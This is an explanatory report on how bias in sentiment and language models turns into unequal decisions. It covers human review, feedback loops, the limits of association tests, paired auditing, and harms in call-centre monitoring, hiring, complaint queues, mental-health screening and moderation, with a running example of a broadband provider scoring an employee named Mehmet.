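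It can be hard to tell which errors are random. In a test with 20 Turkish names, half might lose 0.3 points and half might gain 0.3. The average gap would be zero, and the differences between names would look like noise. But Mehmet has only one name. If it is one that lowers the score, he loses 0.3 points on average, however many of his messages are scored. A company that scores individual staff should therefore check the results for their own names as well as the group average.

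Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the size of the gap varied substantially when they retrained the same model from a different random starting point, even though its performance on reviews hardly changed. Racial gaps remained even after they trained each model five times and took a majority vote to reduce this variation. A company usually runs one version, so any bias that version picked up by chance affects every message it scores. For the company's staff and customers, that bias is as consistent as one learned from the training data.

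### Reviewers who follow the score

Many organisations have a person review a score before it affects anyone. In a University of Washington news release (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI for hiring said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Whether review helps depends on how reviewers use the score. The relevant studies concern hiring, lending and child protection, so they apply to sentiment scores only by analogy.

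In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job candidates in four minutes. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, all with equally good CVs. The fifth was obviously unqualified and was included to disguise the experiment's purpose. Participants had to choose more people from one racial group than from the other, so their choices showed which group they favoured. Across 1,526 decisions, the researchers compared choices made without advice with those made after seeing a simulated AI's recommendations.

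Without advice, participants filling well-paid jobs favoured white candidates 49% of the time. When the simulated AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, a level based on tests of real models, participants favoured them 75% of the time. When it recommended only white candidates, participants followed it 90% of the time. They followed advice against white candidates just as closely. Participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still changed their choices in some conditions.

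This is strong evidence that people repeat biased advice when they have little else to go on. But the researchers had made the four serious candidates almost equal, so the participants lost nothing by following the advice. A recruiter who could see that the AI had passed over a much better candidate might well have objected. The participants also weren't choosing people they would have to work with.

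Professionals with money at stake relied on the advice much less, but it still influenced them. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if an applicant they picked performed well. Some had no help. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them which AI had produced the grades.

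Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without an AI, they slightly favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against both women and Italians. A shift from 50% to 55% is barely noticeable in one decision, but it changes 50 decisions in every 1,000. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

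### Reviewers who correct it

A technical fault at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania led to a more encouraging result. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its call workers a program that rated the risk to a child from 1 to 20, to help them decide which reports to investigate. A worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the program scored the risk that the child would be removed from home at 18 or higher. The fault made the program show some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores it should have shown.

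The workers often noticed when a displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. They were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They sent on 57% of the reports that the program wrongly marked as needing an investigation, compared with 66% of all reports with this mark.

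De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to what else they knew. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the program misread them. They had also done the job before the program existed. However, the wrong scores weren't tied to race or sex, so the study doesn't show that the workers would have noticed a small, consistent gap between groups. A displayed score of 5 looks wrong for a family with an alarming history, but a 12 that should have been 11 looks plausible, even if every family in one group is scored a point too high.

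Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, partly corrected a gap of this more consistent kind. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies for which a program had recommended candidates from a database of CVs. They divided the selection rate for available women by the rate for available men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. For vacancies where recruiters consulted the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 among the program's top choices, 0.79 among the candidates recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.85 once recruiters had added people they found through their own searches.

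The benchmark is every available CV, including those of people unsuited to the job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove a fault. The improvement is still informative, because the recruiters and the program were choosing for the same vacancies. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender in the search results, which makes it less likely that recruiters were just counting women. Recruiters also selected more equally the more closely they looked. The ratio was lowest for candidates they had only seen in a list and highest for those they contacted.

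These studies disagree about how much people rely on a score, but together they suggest that reviewers are more likely to correct one when they have their own information about the case, time to use it and experience of deciding without the program. A manager who sees only Mehmet's average of 3.93 has no basis for questioning it. If the manager also reads his messages, they can find some that deserved a higher score, although many of the low scores will look reasonable on their own.

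The effect of human review also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the company flags 22 of every 100 messages about Mehmet when it should flag 10, and a reviewer reads all the flagged messages and clears half of the 12 mistakes. That leaves 16 flags, still well above 10. The same reviewer would not help second-language customers, whose complaints never get flagged. To find those complaints, someone has to read the unflagged messages.

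### How outcomes become data

The results of a decision can enter the model's next set of training data. Jobindex's recommendation program was trained on whether candidates replied positively or negatively when recruiters contacted them, so it had no such data on people nobody had contacted. In earlier years recruiters also saw names and photographs, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the program may have learned biases from that period. If so, those biases persisted after the company hid the photographs. Jobindex didn't retrain the program during the 27-month study, so the data can't show whether the recruiters' corrections would have improved the next version.

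The broadband provider could create a similar loop by treating reviewed scores as correct labels. If reviewers mostly accept the model's scores, its errors become training examples. A later model with the same errors would also look accurate when tested against those labels.

Some loops hide a fault instead of strengthening it. If Mehmet's manager responds to his low average by sending him only to easy jobs, his customers will be happier and his score may climb back above 4. The manager will appear to have dealt with a weak employee, though the model still underrates messages about Mehmet as much as before. Second-language customers who leave after slow replies stop sending complaints, so the monthly average may also improve without any improvement in the model.

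A loop occasionally corrects an error. A customer whose first message got a 3 may write again in much stronger words, get a 1 and go to the front of the queue. This limits the damage for people who are willing and able to complain twice, but it does less for someone who struggled to write the first message in English.

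## Whether bias scores predict unequal decisions

Researchers have cited allocational harm far more often than they have measured it. Measuring it requires tracing how a model's scores affect decisions, which takes time and is hard for a developer who doesn't know which cut-off a company will use. Testing a model for negative associations is much easier, and could replace that work if models with stronger associations reliably produced more unequal outcomes.

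An association test measures what a model links with a group, such as whether it links migrants' names with unpleasant words. An outcome test measures how a finished system treats members of the group, such as how often it selects them for a job. A score gap is unusual because it reflects an association but is also a difference in the number the company uses. Most studies that compare the two kinds of test concern tasks other than sentiment analysis, though some of those tasks are much closer to it than others.

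### Associations in word embeddings

Early researchers on bias often tried to fix word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Developers built classifiers on these embeddings, and researchers assumed that a less biased embedding would make a fairer classifier. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

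They measured associations with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. To check whether science words are more "male" than arts words, a tester first calculates for each word w

s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

and then

WEAT = Σ s(science words) − Σ s(arts words)

Suppose "physics" has average similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, so its s is 0.2, and "poetry" has 0.3 and 0.4, so its s is −0.1. With only these two words, the WEAT score is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. A score of 0 would mean that neither subject was more male than the other.

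One application was coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system does better on "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" than on the same sentence with "she". The other was hate speech detection in English and Spanish, where the researchers compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups. To vary the bias in the embeddings, they removed some sentences from the training text or shifted the positions of words in an already trained embedding. They then trained a new system on each version, producing hundreds of systems.

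No correlation between bias scores and unequal decisions held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest exception was coreference with one of the two embedding types, which showed a moderate correlation. In English hate speech detection, the correlation between the bias score and the gap in missed hate speech was moderately positive with one way of altering the embedding and moderately negative with the other. The Spanish test of migrants' names and unpleasant words, which is the most like a test for negative sentiment, showed a positive correlation in only one narrow condition, and the researchers attributed that to noise.

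Hate speech detection resembles sentiment analysis, since both involve labelling short texts. But WEAT measures associations only in the embedding, and the rest of the system learned from labelled examples. That training could strengthen an association, cancel it or make it irrelevant. Results for newer language models fit this explanation fairly well. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some studies of fine-tuned models found weak links between the two kinds of bias, while studies of prompted models and of summarisation found stronger ones.

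### Matching the two tests

Another possible explanation is that the two tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that the earlier study's WEAT word lists included school subjects, while its coreference test was about occupations. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from each outcome test's data. The table gives the range of correlations across their settings.

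| Outcome test | Standard word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference and very little for hate speech. This is probably because coreference depends on whether a system links "he" to "physician", which is nearly what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so detecting hate speech depends on much more than single words.

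Katô and Miyao also used a measure that is itself a tiny sentiment model. It learns from lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and then rates how negative other words are. When they applied it to European American and African American first names, its correlations with racial gaps in hate speech detection ranged from −0.07 to 0.24, and none was statistically significant. Of the tests in the two embedding studies, this one is the most relevant to the question about sentiment models, but it is a poor match because the names refer to people being written about, while the racial gaps are between tweets in different dialects and so concern the writers.

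Even with the strong coreference result, the association test can't replace the outcome test, and Katô and Miyao warn against using it that way. An embedding with a WEAT score of 0 could still produce a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, matched the bias test and the decision test even more closely. They asked GPT-4 to pair each word in a list with one of two groups, then to make a related choice between two people. For example, GPT-4 had to suggest which of two children in a drawing competition, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". The word pairings gave an association score from −1 to 1. Each one-point increase multiplied the odds of a choice against the marginalised group by about 2.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%.

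This is evidence of a link, but the study's design made a link easier to find. Both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4 had already written its associations before it made the choice. Assigning "painful" to a child is also hardly different from associating the word with the child's race. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, which is closer to how a sentiment model scores messages.

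Bias tests can disagree even when they cover the same topic. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared seven language models on three abstract tests of gender and occupation, and on three tests of the same theme based on realistic writing tasks, such as bedtime stories. The model that looked least biased on the abstract tests was also the least biased on the realistic ones only as often as expected by chance. These tasks involve generating text rather than scoring it, so the results are only indirect evidence about sentiment models.

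### Tracing errors to a model's internal representations

A correlation between an association and an unequal outcome doesn't show that the association causes the outcome, since the same training data could produce both. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues tried to isolate the cause in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning* (2023). Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar items similar internal representations, without labels. The researchers removed 99% of the pictures of one class, such as cars, from the training data. The model's representations of cars then moved closer to those of trucks.

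They compared three classifiers:

1. The representations and the final labelling step both came from balanced data.
2. The representations came from data with few cars, but the labelling step came from balanced data.
3. Both came from data with few cars.

The third classifier mistook cars for trucks about 80 percentage points more often than the first. The second made this mistake about 6 points more often than the first, and that increase must come from its representations, since nothing else had changed. Most of the third classifier's increase therefore came from the lack of cars in the final step. The changed representations mattered more for some other classes, and lowered accuracy on pictures of deer by 15.5 points.

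This experiment is very far from sentiment analysis. The paper calls the merged representations a "representation harm" and the wrong labels an "allocation harm", but nobody sees the representations, and mislabeling a car doesn't deny anyone a job. Maity and colleagues also trained a model on about 400,000 online biographies, and its representations of female attorneys were slightly closer to those of female paralegals than to those of male attorneys. They couldn't repeat the causal analysis there because they had no balanced set of biographies. The car experiment supports the general point that a distortion inside a model can cause errors later, but it doesn't show how often negative associations with a social group cause such errors.

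### When other evidence settles the matter

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight current language models 1,032 prompts each about Chilean surnames. In the association test, each model divided 100 points among possible status levels for a person's school or university, knowing only the surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to surnames associated with the elite than to common ones. All eight gave more high-status points to elite surnames than to other rare surnames, so rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern.

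In the outcome test, the models scored fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, using the same record with an elite surname and with a common one. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association, at 62 points, but its average scores for the two versions differed by 0.01 points. For five models, the difference was small enough to count as practically zero under a preset limit of 0.10 standard deviations. Results for two others were too variable to judge. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations, too close to the limit to rule out a larger effect.

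The correlation between association and effect across the eight models was 0.201 (p = 0.633). This is weak evidence by itself, because with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and because there was little inequality in the decisions for anything to correlate with. The results for Gemini and similar models are more informative, since they show that a model can have a very strong association and still treat applicants equally. Abdullah X didn't carry out the planned repeat runs because the project had spent $7.10, over its $6.75 limit for starting them.

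The surnames conveyed status rather than negativity, and every record included four kinds of relevant evidence. With that much evidence, a surname adds little information that a model can use. Surnames might have mattered more if the records had been nearly empty.

Police dispatch is a good test of this explanation. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 language models assign emergency calls to one of five priority levels. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of transcripts that differed only in a demographic detail, such as whether someone wore Islamic dress, and collected 19,800 answers. For violence in progress, the detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. When the right priority was unclear, as with a man loitering near a monument, the average change was 0.207 levels, about 14 times as large. The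 researchers didn't run an association test, so they can't say whether stronger associations produced larger changes.

Sentiment models may behave in the same way, which would help explain why some language models did so well on test sentences that state an emotion outright. A name is more likely to change the score of a factual message such as "Mehmet came round and fixed the router", which could reasonably be scored 3 or 4.

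An association can also lead to decisions in opposite directions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) found that seven language models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". When the models had to give a single medical appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender patient, four favoured the transgender patient for HIV tests and mental health appointments, while most favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology. Adding symptoms of equal urgency to both patients' records reduced the differences but didn't remove them. A tester who saw only the association scores would probably have expected the models to favour cisgender patients for every type of appointment.

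### When the score itself makes the decision

In the surname and appointment studies, an association could affect the outcome only if the model used it when answering a separate question. The broadband provider's bonus scheme has no such step, so any point the sentiment model deducts from a message about Mehmet directly lowers his average. Evidence that associations often don't affect models' decisions therefore gives little reason to think his bonus is unaffected.

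This argument applies only to a gap in the scores the company uses, not to one measured on template sentences. The score may also be only one input, as when a queue depends mainly on how long people have waited. And if the provider asked a language model to read each message and choose the order of replies directly, any negative association would again be internal to the model, and the provider couldn't assume it affected the order.

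Even when an application uses the scores directly, a tester's summary of them can fail to predict the outcome. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) had ten language models score candidates in two selection tasks. In one, the models judged whether résumés with names suggesting race and sex suited a job. In the other, they graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then repeatedly selected the highest scorers and calculated how well different bias measures predicted the gaps in selection rates between groups.

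| Correlation with the selection gap | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all candidates | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The rank-biserial correlation compares every member of one group with every member of the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's member ranks higher, minus the share in which the second group's member does. Suppose four people in group A score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.59, and four in group B all score 0.89. Both groups average 0.89, so the difference in averages is zero. But group A's member ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and group B's in four, so the correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If three places go to the highest scorers, group A gets them all.

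Cyberey and colleagues think the average worked better for essays because those scores were more evenly spread. Most résumé scores were bunched near the top, with a few very low ones that moved the average without affecting who was selected. The rank-based measure did well partly because selection itself depends on rank, which is also a good reason to use it when an application ranks people.

Essay grading is the closest of these tasks to sentiment analysis, because the models scored each text from 1 to 5. This suggests that a difference in average sentiment scores can predict unequal outcomes well. But individual sentiment scores often cluster at 1 and 5, so the provider shouldn't assume that the same is true of its complaints queue.

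A cut-off can also exaggerate a mild preference. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer. In one test, the models guessed a child's sex from a phrase that gave no clue to it. Counting only "girl" and "boy", one model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but when its top answer named either sex, it was "girl" 89% of the time. An application that acts on the top answer would turn this modest preference into a much larger imbalance.

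### Running the application on matched cases

A direct test is to put matched cases through the whole application and compare the outcomes. For the bonus scheme, the provider could take a few months of real messages about Martin, change the name to Mehmet wherever the rest of the message still makes sense, and calculate the bonus from each set. For the complaints queue, it could ask native and second-language speakers to describe the same faults in their own words. It could then add each message to a copy of a real day's queue and record how long the reply would have taken.

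The test has to use the same model version, prompt and decision rule as the live system. Havinga found that one version of the decision model Jev answered "non-binary" to 66% of the neutral children's phrases, and the next version did so for 47%. A company that had asked for the latest version would have received the new one without changing its code.

Running some cases twice, unchanged, also helps. Jev's top answer changed in 135 of 9,450 identical requests, so a few differences between Martin and Mehmet could be due to chance. A version with no name can reveal effects that the name pairs miss. In Abdullah X's study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower with any type of surname than with none, which a comparison of elite and common surnames alone would not have shown.

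The number of cases tested matters because decisions may change rarely. Havinga's test covered 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Swapping a man for a woman changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 top answers, depending on the model. At the lowest rate, about 1%, a test of 100 independent pairs would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding no change.

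Running the software is cheap, since all of Havinga's requests to Jev cost about one dollar, but involving people is expensive. If supervisors can overrule a score, the test has to include them, preferably without telling them which messages are tests. The provider could ask staff to agree in advance to occasional test messages, and handle these outside the normal queues so that no real customer waits longer.

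A developer that sells a sentiment model to many companies can't run all of their applications, but it can publish paired scores so that each company can count how many decisions change at its own cut-off. Association tests can still help find faults worth following up, and Bai and colleagues recommend theirs as a first indicator rather than a conclusive test.

Outcome tests can also miss representational harm. The monthly report's page of low-scoring agents would pass a test that recorded only pay and reply times. To find that harm, the provider would have to show managers the page with and without the fault and ask what they concluded about the staff.

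## How the same fault plays out in different applications

The broadband provider uses its scores for a report, a queue and a bonus scheme. Other organisations use similar models to rate staff, look for people in distress or measure how chatbots describe religions. Score gaps and reliability gaps can occur in all of these applications, but the applications differ in who is harmed, which errors do the most harm and how easily someone can correct them.

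Researchers have documented sentiment scoring in call centres, but not whether it treats groups differently. For most other applications, they have measured faults in models, often on tweets or test sentences, but have not traced those faults to a loss suffered by a particular person.

### Staff monitoring

Call centres are a well-documented case of sentiment scores affecting pay. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents face constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Supervisors used to judge agents on a sample of their calls, but the software can score all of them.

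The union representatives say that sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For someone with a monthly bonus of £250, that would be up to £100. The 40% figure is an upper limit from interviews, not an average from payroll records, so it doesn't show what a typical agent gains or loses.

Some workers reported unexplained drops in their performance scores after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers usually tell them that it analyses only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubt this and suggest that the software may be sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse staff, such as autistic people. Pannini and Benassi report this as a concern, not as a measured difference in scores. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has the same concern about scoring fast-food workers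 on warmth, which she calls "sort of pseudoscience" in EPIC's *Fast Company* item of November 2026.

Software that analyses the sound of a voice could plausibly mistake an unfamiliar intonation for irritation, and software that analyses a transcript depends on the speech recogniser that produced it. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) linked recognition errors on African American speakers to particular vowel pronunciations, such as saying "pin" and "pen" alike. The counts were small, with Apple's and Google's systems each making four such errors.

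The number of wrong words in a transcript is a poor guide to how much the errors matter. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested voice assistants that answer questions about money. One recogniser had a word error rate of almost 50% when other speech overlapped with the user's, but the assistant still got the request exactly right 67% of the time because most of the errors involved filler words. Only 43.3% of 61,786 transcriptions reproduced the phrase "last quarter" word for word. Under most conditions, every assistant did worst on a category that combined several regional British accents. Sentiment scores probably also depend on which words are lost, since dropping "sorry" could make an agent look rude while dropping "um" would change nothing.

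Systems that count a few polite words would be especially sensitive to such losses. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports a trial in 500 US restaurants of a system that can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". Tracking these words is much simpler than sentiment analysis. Burger King says the system is for coaching, not for scoring individuals. If managers did compare individuals, though, a worker whose "thank you" the recogniser often missed would seem less friendly than a colleague who said it just as often.

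The effect also depends on whose words the software scores. If a company judges call-center agents by how angry their customers sound, software that misreads the customers' dialect as anger lowers the agents' scores, whatever accent the agents have. Two equally good agents could get different bonuses because they answer calls from different parts of the country. A test that compared scores by the agents' ethnicity might miss this.

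Because agents take so many calls, random errors matter less than consistent ones linked to accent or dialect. Someone also has to be able to correct errors. In some of the call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, and agents seem less negative about the software where this is easy. That is evidence about how fair the system feels, but it doesn't show that managers find the errors. Many managers seem to have a limited understanding of how the scoring works.

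Some objections would remain even if the scores were equally accurate for everyone. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and probate, uses an OpenAI system to assess more than 50 aspects of each client call and give managers a percentage score. In *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), an anonymous employee objects to having every word monitored. The firm replies that the system helps it support staff and keep its service empathetic, and that it has received no formal complaints. Rose doesn't list the aspects assessed, so it isn't clear how far the score depends on sentiment.

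Employers can also score staff messages by team instead of by person. Green (2026) notes in *Employee listening* that this can reveal a falling mood but not its cause. A low score may also come from the model itself. A disabled employees' network would use the word "disabled" often, and several common sentiment tools give lower scores to sentences with disability terms. If members were only discussing wheelchair ramps, their channel could still get a low average, and a manager might wrongly conclude that they were unhappy or difficult.

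### Hiring

In hiring, a score can decide whether an applicant reaches the next stage. Some employers ask applicants to record answers to set questions without an interviewer, and software or a recruiter then rates the recordings.

An error is harder to recover from in hiring than in a call centre. The applicant may have only one recording, so a bad score doesn't average out over hundreds of others, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the software misread an answer. The same error can also repeat across employers. If ten recruiters each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, all ten would do so about once in 10 million cases. But if ten employers used the same software, and it misread the way the applicant speaks, all ten could reject them.

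*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) comes fairly close to testing whether models judge tone differently by group. The researchers had language models act as hiring managers and rate interview answers from 1 to 5. Every model marked down answers with hedging language, such as "I think". To imitate an accent, the researchers left out articles, as in "I led team of five", because many learners of English from South Korea and Eastern Europe do this. About half of the models showed no significant bias against these answers. An employer can't tell from this whether its own system is fair, and missing articles are only one feature of second-language English.

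*Exploring the Implementation of AI in Early Onset Interviews* (2025) describes a small experiment that varied an interviewee's tone and knowledge separately, to see whether tone changed an AI interviewer's rating. All the answers came from the same automated voice, which kept differences between voices out of the results, but the experiment therefore can't show whether the AI treats accents differently.

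Transcription errors can hurt an applicant even when a person does the scoring instead of a model. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers gave lower ratings to a speaker and the content of a talk when the subtitles contained errors. The penalty was about the same for speakers with and without a standard American accent. But earlier research found more transcription errors in video interviews by people with non-standard accents, so they would incur the penalty more often. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a previous experiment by Kim and colleagues found that subtitle errors made no difference to ratings.

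Applicants can also suffer before they are scored. One person interviewed for *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) said that masking an accent is stressful, and another described one-way interviews as "performing to silence". Several participants objected more to the one-sided format than to the AI. More accurate scoring might reduce the pressure to hide an accent, but applicants would still have no one to talk to during the interview.

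None of these studies followed real applicants from a sentiment score to a job offer or rejection. They make unequal rejection plausible, and some applicants already feel the stress.

### Customer complaints

When a company scores complaints, the score usually determines how soon someone replies and perhaps which team replies. The worst error is usually to miss a serious complaint, and how much harm that does depends on what the company sells. A customer with a slow router can wait three days for an answer without much harm, but if an energy company takes that long to notice a message about a broken boiler, a family could be left without heating.

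Errors can affect two groups of customers in opposite ways. In the tweets that Dorn and colleagues studied, emotion models wrongly detected anger much more often when the text had many features of African American English. If that also happened with customer emails, calm messages in the dialect would move up the queue while complaints by second-language customers moved down. If one group waited a day less than it should and an equally large group waited a day more, a company that combined them as "minority customers" would find that their average wait was the same as everyone else's.

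As with the angry callers, moving up the queue isn't always a benefit. The evidence is also indirect, because people probably write to companies more formally than they tweet, and using fewer dialect features might lead to fewer errors.

Sentiment models can miss complaints about discrimination. A customer might write, "Your engineer saw my headscarf and left without coming in." The sentence contains no emotion word, so a model that relies on such words could score it as neutral. The company would then be slow to learn about one of the most serious things its staff can do. To find such messages, the company needs to look for what happened as well as how the customer felt.

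### Mental-health screening

A screening tool analyzes what people write and flags those whom someone should check on. In this setting, an unflattering average sentiment score for a group does little harm if nobody sees it, but missing one person in distress can leave that person in danger.

Suppose a counselling service uses a tool to screen messages from 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 people in each group are in serious distress. The tool misses 20 of them in group A and 50 in group B. It also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900 people in each group. Each false alarm leads to a short, unnecessary phone call, while each miss means that someone who needs help doesn't get a call.

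Lowering the cut-off for everyone might find another 10 people in distress in group A and 30 in group B, but raise false alarms from 90 to 270 per group. The service would make 360 more unnecessary calls to find these 40 people, or nine for each additional person found. Many services would think this worthwhile if they had the staff.

A false alarm could do serious harm if a flag led to something worse than a phone call, such as the service sending the police or an employer telling the person's manager. A group whose ordinary speech the model flagged would then need protection from false alarms as much as from misses.

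SpanEmo, the popular model that detected too much anger in African American English, also missed sadness about three times as often in tweets dense with the dialect as in other tweets. The other models in Dorn and colleagues' comparison missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. A screening tool with these errors could make a group's messages look unusually negative while overlooking many of its saddest members. It could also lead staff to treat someone in distress as hostile. A tester who compared only average negativity could wrongly conclude that the tool overdetects distress in the group.

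A sad tweet doesn't establish that its writer is depressed, and the study of depression in Facebook posts suggests that even correct emotion labels may not identify depression equally well in every group. Dorn and colleagues, who measured unequal detection of an emotion, advise caution when drawing conclusions about mental health from social media. Their study doesn't show whether people have gone without care as a result. A service could learn that only by finding out what happened to the people its tool didn't flag.

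### Moderation and ranking

A platform can use sentiment scores to hide posts or to decide how many people see them. Sentiment is a crude way to detect abuse, since "My grandmother died this morning" is negative but harmless. A platform might more plausibly use it to rank posts, for example by putting cheerful ones first.

When a site hides posts with low sentiment scores, a low score for an identity term hides some of the group's own speech, because people often use such terms about themselves. Suppose deaf users wrote 1,000 of a site's 100,000 posts. The word "deaf" appears in 20% of their posts and 1% of everyone else's, and the site wrongly hides 15% of each group's posts that contain it. The site then wrongly hides 30 of the deaf users' posts (3%) and about 149 of everyone else's (0.15%).

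| | Posts | Posts with "deaf" | Wrongly hidden | Share of all their posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf users | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 3% |
| Other users | 99,000 | 990 | About 149 | 0.15% |

Deaf users have 20 times as large a share of their posts hidden as other users do. A moderator who only counted authors might miss this, because most of the hidden posts are by people who aren't deaf. Deaf users' posts about getting an interpreter in hospital reach fewer people, while their posts about football still appear. This is an allocational harm because it takes an audience away from them, and a representational harm because it makes deaf people less visible to everyone else.

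Switching to a model that scores toxicity may not help. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* found larger disparities in toxicity scores than in sentiment scores, especially for race and sexual orientation.

A dialect can have a similar effect without any identity term. Three of the four strongest models that Dorn and colleagues compared wrongly detected disgust 2.3 to 2.9 times as often in tweets with many features of African American English. Swearing that isn't hostile may explain some of this. In "We was at some random-ass bar", for example, "random-ass" just adds emphasis. A platform that hid posts for expressing disgust would probably hide too many by speakers of African American English, though these results come from emotion models, not a platform's decisions.

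### Opinion research, public consultations and product reviews

A researcher who averages thousands of posts doesn't judge any individual, but a consistent score gap still distorts the result:

reported difference = real difference + difference in the model's average error

Suppose residents of two districts are equally pleased with a new tram line, but the model scores responses from one district 0.12 points too low. The council will tend to find a difference of 0.12 that doesn't exist. As with the bonuses, a larger sample doesn't remove the error and only makes the false result more convincing.

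The council might then spend money in the wrong district, which would affect residents who never answered the survey. Describing one district as unhappy or hostile in a report could also harm its reputation, even if spending did not change.

Across the models that Dorn and colleagues ran on all 2.7 million tweets, predicted anger fell as a neighbourhood's share of white residents rose, with a median correlation of −0.51, while predicted joy rose, with a correlation of 0.27. The neighbourhoods with the most predicted anger included View Park-Windsor Hills and Leimert Park, which have some of the largest Black populations in the area. A map of these predictions would make Black neighbourhoods look angrier, and part of that difference could come from the models.

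SpanEmo's false alarm rate for anger is 25% for tweets with few dialect features and 60% for tweets with many. To see how much this gap could matter, imagine two neighbourhoods where 10% of tweets are truly angry, and suppose the model detects 80% of those. In neighbourhood A, all tweets have few dialect features, so the false alarm rate is 25%. In neighbourhood B, half the tweets have many, so the rate is halfway between 25% and 60%, or 42.5%.

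- A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30.5% marked angry
- B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.425 × 90% = 46.25% marked angry

The neighbourhoods are equally angry, but B looks about one and a half times as angry as A. The size of this apparent difference would depend on the cut-off.

Researchers can do something about this that a call-centre manager can't. If they know the model's error rates for each neighbourhood, they can correct the totals:

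true share = (share marked − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For B this gives (0.4625 − 0.425) / (0.8 − 0.425) = 0.1, the correct 10%. The formula doesn't identify which tweets the model got wrong, so it can't help judge the people who wrote them. It also needs good estimates of the error rates. If the false alarm rate in B were really 40% and the researchers used 42.5%, the total they were correcting would be different and they would get the wrong answer.

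Changes over time can be more reliable than comparisons between groups. If the model always scores one district 0.12 too low, the error cancels when the council compares that district's result this year with last year's. It won't cancel if the council changes models in between, or if residents start writing about a subject the model handles badly.

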